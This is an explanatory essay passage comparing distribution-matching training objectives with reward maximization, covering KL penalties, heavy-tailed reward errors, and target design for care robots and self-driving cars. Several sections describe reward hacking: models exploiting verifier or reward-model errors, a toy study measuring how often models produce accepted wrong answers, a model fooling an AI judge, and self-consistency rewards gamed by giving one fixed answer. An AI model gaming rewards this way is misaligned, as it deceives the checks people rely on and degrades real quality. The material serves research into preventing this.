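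GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target. Their method, MARA, sets a reward threshold for good answers and adjusts the rewards above it so that the target makes all good answers equally likely. In the three-answer example, if only the clear and terse answers counted as good, the terse one would receive an extra reward of β × ln 2. With MARA, many runs of the number experiment learned to write "1" and "2" about equally often. So a matching objective can preserve variety, but only if its target is chosen to include it.

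### Matching rewards in reasoning models

The best-known test of matching on harder problems is *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which turned rewards into a target distribution and trained models to match it, with a small extra network to estimate Z for each question. The paper compares this method with GRPO and PPO, two standard reward-maximizing methods. The mathematics scores below are average accuracies over six benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem. The programming ratings are for a different model, also with 7 billion parameters.

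| Training | Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | Mathematics, 32 billion parameters | Codeforces programming rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 22.7% | 887 |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% | 1314 |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% | 1403 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% | 1549 |

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored how varied the solutions to competition problems were, and gave FlowRL nearly twice PPO's score. With the larger model, PPO or GRPO did better than FlowRL on two of the six benchmarks.

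It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from matching. FlowRL's target is the reference model multiplied by an exponential of the reward, which has the same form as the optimum of ordinary training with a KL penalty. FlowRL therefore changes how training reaches the target, and the effective strength of the penalty, more than it changes the kind of goal. Performance also depends heavily on other details. When Zhu and colleagues removed a correction for learning from answers written by an earlier version of the model, the smaller model's average fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, well below both GRPO and PPO.

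In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the network for estimating Z contributed almost nothing. Accuracy was 35.6% with the network and 36.2% when they replaced its output with random noise. Z is the same for every answer to a given question, so an error in it has no effect on average when the model learns from its own current answers. Such errors do make training erratic, and FlowRL's updates became enormous in 55 of 421 steps.

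Liu and colleagues instead estimated Z by averaging over the group of answers the model had already written for each question. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a Codeforces rating of 2048, 144 points above FlowRL at the same size, and the method also worked on a 235-billion-parameter model. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) keeps GRPO's reward objective and adds a separate term for matching a distribution within each group.

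These results are useful for judging accuracy and variety, but they don't show whether a matching objective resists exploitation. That is because the benchmarks score answers by correctness and don't include a reward error that the model could exploit.

### Why the target inherits the flaw

As the earlier conversion of rewards into targets showed, an error in the reward becomes an error in the target. Suppose the padded answer is actually wrong, and should have had a reward of 0 instead of 1.5:

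| Answer | Correct target, β = 1 | Flawed target, β = 1 | Correct target, β = 0.1 | Flawed target, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.640 | 0.563 | 0.667 | 0.038 |
| Terse | 0.320 | 0.282 | 0.333 | 0.019 |
| Padded | 0.039 | 0.155 | 0.000005 | 0.943 |

An error of e in an answer's reward multiplies that answer's odds in the target by exp(e/β). In this example, the factor is about 4.5 when β is 1 and more than 3 million when β is 0.1. In the second case, a model that matches the flawed target perfectly gives the wrong answer 94% of the time. A larger β reduces the damage, but the model also learns less from the correct parts of the reward.

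*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that a KL penalty limits how much a model changes but not the direction of the change. The penalty depends only on the model and the reference, so it is the same whichever answers are correct.

Some exploits also need only a small change to the model's output. One training method works without an answer key by rewarding a model when its final answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts. The model can get this reward by giving the same final answer every time. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) treats this as a shortcut with a small KL penalty, since it changes only a few words at the end, whereas distorting the whole chain of reasoning incurs a penalty that grows with the chain's length.

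### An experiment that measures exploitation

Li and colleagues measured exploitation directly in a setting small enough that they could calculate every probability. They trained a tiny language model on 64 multiplication problems, with 100 possible answers to each. The checker accepted the correct answer and, by design, one particular wrong answer. They tracked the *hack fraction*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, averaged over the problems.

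In theory, a KL penalty leaves the hack fraction the same as in the reference model. The checker gives the right answer and the accepted wrong answer the same reward, so their ratio doesn't change at any β. Suppose a model starts out giving the right answer 60% of the time, the accepted wrong answer 10% of the time and other wrong answers 30% of the time. As β approaches zero, the right answer rises to 86% and the accepted wrong answer to 14%. The accepted wrong answer becomes more common, but the hack fraction stays at one in seven.

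This failure is milder than that of the padded answer, which the reward model scored above the good ones. When a checker gives good and bad answers the same score, training preserves the model's existing tendency to cheat, whereas scoring the bad answer higher strengthens that tendency.

Training didn't reach the theoretical optimum, however. Li and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, used ten random starts for each condition, and varied how many problems accepted the same wrong answer. The hack fraction started at about 0.128:

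| Problems that accept the same wrong answer | Final hack fraction | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 64 | 0.025 | 97.4% |
| All 64 | 0.160 | 84.0% |

The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a wrong answer that earns a reward on one problem becomes more likely on others too. Training on the other problems corrects this if most of them don't reward the answer, but nothing corrects it if they all do. The pattern disappeared when each problem had its own parameters. Results varied widely around the average of 0.160, from 0.02 to 0.56, but with a higher learning rate the hack fraction rose in all ten runs, by 0.6 on average.

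The experiment is very small, but it is an unusually clean test of the theory. Even where exploitation fell, the cause was how the problems shared parameters. Distribution matching would have left the hack fraction at its starting level.

### Errors with heavy tails

The errors above were modest. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study reward models that occasionally make enormous ones. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. If the errors have a heavy tail, a language model can get a huge average reward from very rare outputs, which add little KL divergence.

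For example, suppose the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail, or with probability exp(−t), which is a light one. A new model can add about 10 to its average reward by exceeding t with probability 10/t and otherwise copying the reference model:

| Reward to exceed, t | How often | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.151 | 9.94 |
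| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that, with the heavy tail, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the reference, while being no more useful than it. Z is then infinite, so there is no target distribution to match. Real models write texts of limited length, which keeps Z finite, but the target can still concentrate on a handful of texts with extremely high scores.

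If the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the optimal model's true quality to any level. To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of random and model-written texts and also searched for texts with very high scores. The rewards appeared to have light tails. Using the best text from the search 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02.

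So the catastrophe is probably not happening in those reward models. But Leo Gao and colleagues had earlier found in experiments that true quality can fall as a model optimizes a learned reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the reward's errors and true quality aren't independent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why current training works as well as it does.

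### Whether other safeguards do better

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports a finding that, at the same distance from the reference model, an explicit KL penalty increased the measured reward but not the true reward. This suggests that staying close to a reference distribution is not a strong defence, since a strong defence should have improved true quality too.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalized steepness in the reward instead of distance from a reference model. They suspected that exploits are often narrow peaks, where a small change in the model causes a large change in reward. In one run, a small model learned to solve school mathematics problems with another language model as the judge. Steepness rose as the model began to fool the judge, and the model's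 true performance collapsed. Penalizing steepness prevented this. It also did better than a KL penalty when the reward came from learned reward models or rule-based checks. The method has no theoretical defence against an error that covers a broad, flat region, but its success counts against the idea that a model must match a reference distribution to avoid reward hacking.

However, one experiment suggests that MARA exploits the quirks of its reward model less than RLOO, a standard method. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a chat model on creative questions and scored it with both the reward model from training and a different one. RLOO scored 15.56 on the training reward and 1.28 on the other. Two versions of MARA scored slightly lower on the training reward, at 15.42 and 15.33, but higher on the other, at 1.45 and 1.60. One possible reason is that MARA treats all answers above its threshold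 as equally good, so the model gets no extra reward for scoring higher. The standard errors are about 0.1, so the result is promising but not conclusive.

A target distribution can also be defined without a task reward. *Sharpening* makes a model favour answers to which it already assigns high probability. In tests on models with 3 billion parameters, *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) found that sampling from a sharpened distribution could compete with training on task rewards, but that training a model to match a sharpened distribution was highly unstable. A sharpened target isn't affected by a reward model's mistakes, but it reinforces any mistake that the original model makes often.

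### From texts to agents in the world

The algebra showing that an error in the reward becomes an error in the target applies to any set of outcomes, including those of a heating controller. Heavy tails may matter even more outside language. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent, whose real profits have heavy tails. Capping its reward would avoid the mathematical problem but would give the agent no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

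Other results apply less well to agents, because a language model completely controls the text it produces, while an agent's outcomes also depend on chance. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same optimum for an agent's whole trajectory, but an agent can reach that optimum only if it can produce the target distribution. For example, the risky route discussed earlier succeeds one time in ten. If success earns one point and β is 0.5, the route succeeds 45% of the time in the target distribution, which no choice of actions can achieve. This is the same problem as in optimistic inference.

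Texts also have nothing that corresponds to the difference between a room's temperature and the thermometer's reading. Training toward a target distribution over texts can make "the room is now warm" a likely sentence without making any room warm. Most of these experiments trained models to give single answers, so the models had few opportunities to gather resources or avoid shutdown.

These results also provide little evidence about goal stability, since the reference model usually stays frozen during training. An exception is Reference Resets, a technique that periodically replaces the reference model with the current one. Ackermann and colleagues found that it improved a model's summaries and kept the reward more accurate. But if training reaches its optimum before each reset, every round multiplies the target by exp(r/β) again. Ten rounds at β = 1 then produce the same distribution as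 one round at β = 0.1, and the padded answer's probability rises from 15% to 94% even though no single round changes the model much.

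## How to write a goal as a distribution

Engineers who fine-tune a language model get most of their target distribution from a reference model and a reward. The designer of a care robot has to write one, and as Torresan and colleagues noted, research on active inference offers little advice on how. The designer must decide what the target covers, how sharp it is, how much probability it gives to unwanted outcomes, what period it applies to, and in which order to compare it with the agent's distribution.

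### What the target covers

A target over observations can lead the agent to tamper with its sensors. Champion and colleagues also showed that there may be no distribution over states that produces such a target. A target over states depends on the agent's model of the world. A target over whole histories keeps later choices consistent with earlier ones, but it is too large to write out. For example, if a care robot helps a resident out of bed each morning, the resident may end up out of bed, still in bed, or on the floor after a fall. With three outcomes each morning, a week has 2,187 possible histories, and a 30-day month has about 206 trillion.

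The designer writes a rule, such as "up with probability 0.9 each morning, independently of other mornings". Under this rule, three consecutive days in bed are no worse than three scattered ones. A more careful rule could make long runs in bed very unlikely.

*Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (Conkey and Hermans, 2020) defines a robot's target distribution only over its final state and uses ordinary cost functions and constraints to deal with obstacles along the way. This keeps the target simple, but the designer also has to get the cost functions right.

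### Variety and uncertainty

A very sharp target brings back the problem of optimizing without limit. A broad target has a different problem, because it doesn't show whether the designer wants varied outcomes or isn't sure which outcome is right. Conkey and Hermans use a goal distribution to express uncertainty, defining it as the robot's belief about which states satisfy the goal.

In one simulation, a planner chose where to release a ball and how fast to roll it, and the goal was a bell-shaped distribution of final positions. A patch of the floor disturbed the ball's motion. A planner that minimized KL divergence rolled the ball close to the patch so that its final positions would be as spread out as the goal, with a divergence of 0.796. A planner that minimized expected surprisal avoided the patch and kept the ball near the centre, with a divergence of 2.272.

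Conkey and Hermans present this as a robot making good use of noise, which is right if somebody wants the ball's position to vary. But if the spread only represents doubt about where the ball should go, the matcher turns that doubt into random variation in where the ball ends up. A designer who doesn't know whether the resident likes tea at eight or at nine doesn't want the robot to pick a time at random every morning. That kind of doubt belongs in the robot's beliefs, where the resident's answer can resolve it.

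### One fall in a hundred

An outcome with a target probability of 1% is one that a matcher will bring about 1% of the time if it can. Suppose the designer knows that about one lift in a hundred ends in a fall, tries to be realistic, and writes a target of 90% up, 9% in bed and 1% fallen. The robot has three ways of working:

- *Careless lifting* gives exactly those figures.
- *Careful lifting* also gets the resident up on 90% of mornings, but only one morning in 10,000 ends in a fall.
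- *No lifting* leaves the resident in bed, apart from one morning in a million when they fall while getting up alone.

The table shows the divergence for four targets. Each has the resident up 90% of the time, but they split the remaining 10% differently between bed and falls.

| Target probability of a fall | Careless lifting | Careful lifting | No lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.010 | 2.408 |
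| 0.01% | 0.037 | 0 | 2.304 |
| One in a billion | 0.152 | 0.001 | 2.303 |
| Zero | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Careless lifting matches the realistic target perfectly, even though the resident falls three or four times a year. Lowering the target probability of a fall to 0.01% makes careful lifting the best option. But if the robot can only lift carelessly, and the designer would rather it didn't lift at all, even a target of one in a billion is too high, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the target probability. The designer would have to set the probability to about 10^−102.

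Giving falls a probability of zero in the target distribution is too strict. Every way of working has some chance of a fall, so every one has an infinite divergence from the target, and the divergence can't distinguish careful lifting from dropping the resident every morning.

A single number sets both how often a fall should happen and how much each fall counts. A designer can separate the two by accepting a set of distributions, such as all those with the resident up 90% of the time and falls on *at most* 0.01% of mornings, and measuring the divergence from the nearest one. The robot then has no reason to add falls, but it also has no reason to reduce them below the limit, and exceeding the limit still adds little to the divergence.

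### The penalties a reward designer would set

A reward designer could give one point for a morning when the resident gets up, nothing for a morning in bed, and a penalty of P points for a fall. No positive value of P gives the robot a reason to cause a fall. If P is between 90 and about 9,100, the reward favors careful lifting over no lifting, and no lifting over careless lifting. A lower penalty makes careless lifting better than not lifting, and a higher one stops the robot from lifting at all.

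This range is wide, but designers in a similar position have ended up far outside it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined published reward functions for self-driving cars. Nine were described in enough detail to compare a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination, and seven of those gave the crash a higher reward.

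Knox and colleagues then converted each penalty into an accident rate. Suppose a completed 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points, a crash halfway costs 1,000, and staying parked earns nothing. Driving and staying parked are equally good if the car completes ten trips for every crash, which is one collision per 105 kilometres. By this measure, none of the nine reward functions required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The most cautious of the nine would approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

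One defence of low penalties is that an agent facing a high one from the start may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. An agent that matches a distribution is less likely to get stuck this way, because a parked car is far from a target in which most trips are completed. But treating inaction as far from the target also made careless lifting look better than no lifting.

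Designers also can't look up the right collision penalty. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that existing car safety standards don't define safety in a form that a reward function could use. Some designers choose the penalty by hand, and others base it on the damage or the speed at impact.

### The period over which the target applies

A daily probability of failure that looks safe can be unsafe over a year. If falls happen on 1% of mornings, the chance of a year without one is 2.5%. For a 99% chance of a year without a fall, the daily probability of a fall has to be about one in 36,000.

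A target for the number of falls over a year creates a quota. If it specifies exactly three falls and there have been none by mid-December, the robot has a reason to cause some. A target that applies to each morning separately avoids this, because earlier mornings don't change today's target. But a separate target for each morning can't limit consecutive days in bed or make up for a week when the hoist was broken.

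### An experiment with four kinds of target

A target can also change from one step to the next, and Torresan and colleagues tested whether this helps. Their agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid, and the goal was the bottom right corner. Each episode had five steps, which allowed four moves. At the start, an agent compared all 256 sequences of four moves, of which only six reach the goal. It could see which square it was in, but it had to learn what each move did, and it kept no record of its past moves.

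The targets differed in two ways. A *hard* goal put nearly all the probability on one square, while a *soft* goal spread it out according to distance from that square. With *goal shaping*, each step had its own target along a route, while without it the final target applied at every step. The researchers ran ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes and recorded how many reached the goal, how the agents scored their plans, and how accurate their learned model of the moves was.

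| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, with shaping | All ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onward |
| Soft, with shaping | Slower to learn, with some failures even after episode 17 |
| Soft, without shaping | At the goal 15% of the time |
| Hard, without shaping | At the goal 14.2% of the time |

The last two figures are better than they look, because the goal is four moves away and an agent can be there for at most one step in five, or 20% of the time. In both groups, success dropped sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, and at least 60% of agents succeeded in most later episodes. With only ten agents in each group, the gap between 15% and 14.2% is weak evidence that the groups differ.

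Shaping gave the best performance, but shaped agents settled on one route and learned little about how the environment responds to moves they didn't need. Agents without shaping found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues think these agents might cope better if something blocked a route, though they didn't test this.

In the experiment, agents without shaping also came to rate some plans that missed the goal above plans that reached it. They had rarely tried these failing plans, so their forecasts for them were vague, and a vague forecast is closer to a sharp target than a confident forecast of the wrong square is.

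For example, suppose the target gives the goal square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. An agent that is certain to be in a wrong square has a divergence of 4.605, while one that is equally likely to be in any square has a divergence of 1.906. A plan that is sure to reach the goal on the fourth move spends three steps in wrong squares and totals 13.9. A plan that leaves all nine squares equally likely at each of the four steps totals 7.6, so it scores better. With shaping, the first plan matches its target at every step and totals 0.3.

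Two things limited the damage. First, the agents took the move with the most total support across all plans, instead of simply following their top-rated plan, and that move was usually a correct one. Second, trying an unfamiliar plan taught them where it led. This gave the agents an extra drive to explore, but that drive came from the term that was supposed to represent their goal.

Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function. A soft goal corresponds to frequent rewards and a hard goal to rare ones. Goal shaping corresponds to *reward shaping*, in which a designer adds rewards for intermediate steps that look helpful. Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of 19 papers on driving. One example is a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Intermediate targets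 can also discourage good behaviour, because an agent that finds a better route scores worse for leaving the marked one.

### Which distribution comes first

The divergences above all put the actual distribution first, an order called *reverse KL*. Putting the target first gives *forward KL*, which seems to solve the problem of zeros because it penalizes outcomes that the agent omits. Conkey and Hermans switch to forward KL whenever a goal has zero probability outside some region.

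Switching to forward KL has alarming effects for the care robot. If the target probability of a fall is zero, careful lifting has a divergence of 0.0001, careless lifting 0.011, and not lifting an infinite one, because the resident never gets up. A fall now increases the divergence only by taking probability away from the other two outcomes. A robot that lifted as before but dropped the resident every second morning would have a divergence of 0.693, which is still better than not lifting. If the target probability of a fall is instead 1%, a robot that never drops the resident has an infinite divergence.

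The order also matters when there are several good outcomes. When Conkey and Hermans gave a simulated car two acceptable destinations, the reverse KL planner drove to one of them, and the forward KL planner stopped in between. They recommend reverse KL for most planning, but note that a surveillance robot might need to stay close to several places at once. *Information Maximizing Curriculum* (2023) describes the same pattern in imitation learning. Forward KL averages over behaviours that the model can't represent together, while reverse KL drops some of them. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the averaged path hits the obstacle.

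*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows how much the results of forward and reverse KL can differ. A tiny model generated sequences of three symbols, and a checker accepted those whose first and last symbols matched. The model's last symbol depended only on the middle one, so it couldn't match a target that spread its probability over all nine valid sequences. With forward KL, the best such model stayed varied, but only 39% of its sequences were valid. With reverse KL and a target that made invalid sequences very unlikely, nearly all of its output was valid, but over 99% of that output was the same sequence.

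Forward KL doesn't guarantee variety either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that an agent with a forward KL penalty still concentrates on one strategy if that strategy's reward is far enough above the rest. For example, if the best strategy starts with a probability of 0.2, leads every other strategy by 0.5 in reward, and the penalty has a weight of 0.01, the other strategies end up with at most 1.6% of the probability. Forward KL does preserve much more variety than a reverse KL penalty of the same weight, which would leave the other strategies with a total probability of less than 10^−20.

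*TMPO* (2026) guarantees that if the forward KL is at most 0.02, every outcome's probability is within 0.1 of its target. The same bound holds for reverse KL, but it is useless for rare dangers, because a robot could drop the resident on 5% of mornings and still be within the bound.

Engineers mostly use reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* describes forward KL as intractable for training language models, whereas reverse KL needs only samples from the model. Two experiments also support this choice, although both measured the distance from an earlier or reference model rather than from a designer's target. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found that forward KL made training steadier but led to worse final performance. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better on mathematics with a small model, probably because forward KL kept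 the answers more varied than was useful.

For a care robot, reverse KL with small but non-zero probabilities is safer, since it at least counts each fall directly. Hafner and colleagues add that the choice of divergence affects the result when the agent can't reach its target, which will be most of the time in a real house.

### Where a target could come from

A designer could copy the numbers from *demonstrations* instead of inventing them, but a matcher would then reproduce the demonstrators' failures at the rate they occurred. Suppose nurses' records show 900 mornings out of bed, 99 in bed and one fall. A matcher aims for one fall in a thousand mornings. A reward maximizer can make better use of the same records. Tan and colleagues describe a common model of noisy choice, in which the probability that people pick an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). If a designer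 applies this model to the three outcomes, the fall gets the lowest utility because it is the rarest, and a maximizer avoids it as far as it can.

That advantage depends on the failures being random. Tan and colleagues stress that people depart from their preferences in systematic ways, and that a bias can't be reliably distinguished from a preference by behaviour alone. If nurses skip the lift whenever the ward is short of staff, either method could wrongly treat this as their preference.

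Perfect records don't solve the problem. If a nurse has helped the resident up 500 times without a fall, the observed frequency of falls is zero, and every plan counts as infinitely bad because it carries some risk of a fall. The usual remedy is to add one imaginary case of each of the three possible outcomes. This gives falls a probability of 1 in 503, so the robot would aim for falls at that rate even though the nurse had none.

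A designer could also delete the failures and keep the successes in their original proportions. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, do this for language models by filtering out wrong answers. The filtered target gives wrong answers zero probability, so they train with a family of divergences between forward and reverse KL. On a test of formal theorem proving, their method beat earlier ones at *coverage*, the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts. A wrong proof on a test can be discarded without harm, but a robot can't filter out a fall after it has happened.

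An *existing reward* is easy to convert, but its errors carry over, and someone still has to choose the scale β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that β is hard to interpret on its own. For 90% of answers to be correct, the weight on the KL penalty has to be 0.23 for a model that starts at 10%, 0.45 for one that starts at 50%, and infinite for one already at 90%. Hafner and colleagues suggest multiplying a learned world model by the exponential of the reward. The resulting distribution then also includes whatever is likely under the world model, even if it is unwanted.

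A target distribution can also come from *stated preferences*. Knox and colleagues observe that people find it hard to give consistent scores but can often say which of two outcomes is better. Comparisons only rank outcomes, however, and a target needs probabilities. The noisy-choice model derives these from how consistently people choose, so people's mistakes affect the target. Suppose people prefer a safe lift to a fall in 99 comparisons out of 100, and the one exception is someone pressing the wrong button. The model then gives odds of 99 to 1, and with β = 1, the robot's target has one fall for every 99 safe lifts.

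Finally, an agent could *learn* its target from its own experience, but such a target drifts toward whatever happens often.

### Whether people can state and check a distribution

The best argument for writing goals as distributions is that people already describe performance as rates. "Nine answers in ten should be correct" means the same thing for any starting model, and anyone with a log of the answers can check it. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how many miles they drive for each time a human driver takes over or the automatic mode switches off. The weights in a reward function have no such fixed meaning. Knox and colleagues learned from the authors how the rewards in eight driving papers were designed, and in every case the authors had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

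Distributions are also convenient when several outcomes would be acceptable. Conkey and Hermans described the ways a robot arm could approach a box as a mixture of six regions around it. The arm couldn't reach about 40% of the hand positions drawn from this mixture. Given the whole mixture as its goal, the planner chose a reachable region 96.4% of the time, without a separate check for reachability.

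The best argument for rewards is that they require less from the designer, who can write "the fewer falls, the better" without saying how many there should be. The designer can also test the reward with one comparison, as Knox and colleagues did with the parked car and the crash. Tan and colleagues also cite research showing that people misjudge very high and very low probabilities, which are the numbers that matter most in a target. These probabilities are also hard to check. To be 95% confident that falls happen on fewer than one morning in a million, an inspector would need about three million mornings without a fall, or 8,200 years of a single robot's work.

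Knox and colleagues convert penalties into accident rates, which gives rewards some of the clarity of distributions because a designer can write a penalty and then see the accident rate it allows. A target that includes a 1% chance of a fall has no equally simple fix. Distributions are therefore better for specifying everyday outcomes that have a right amount, such as room temperature or how often the resident gets up. For harms that should happen as rarely as possible, a penalty or an upper limit is safer.
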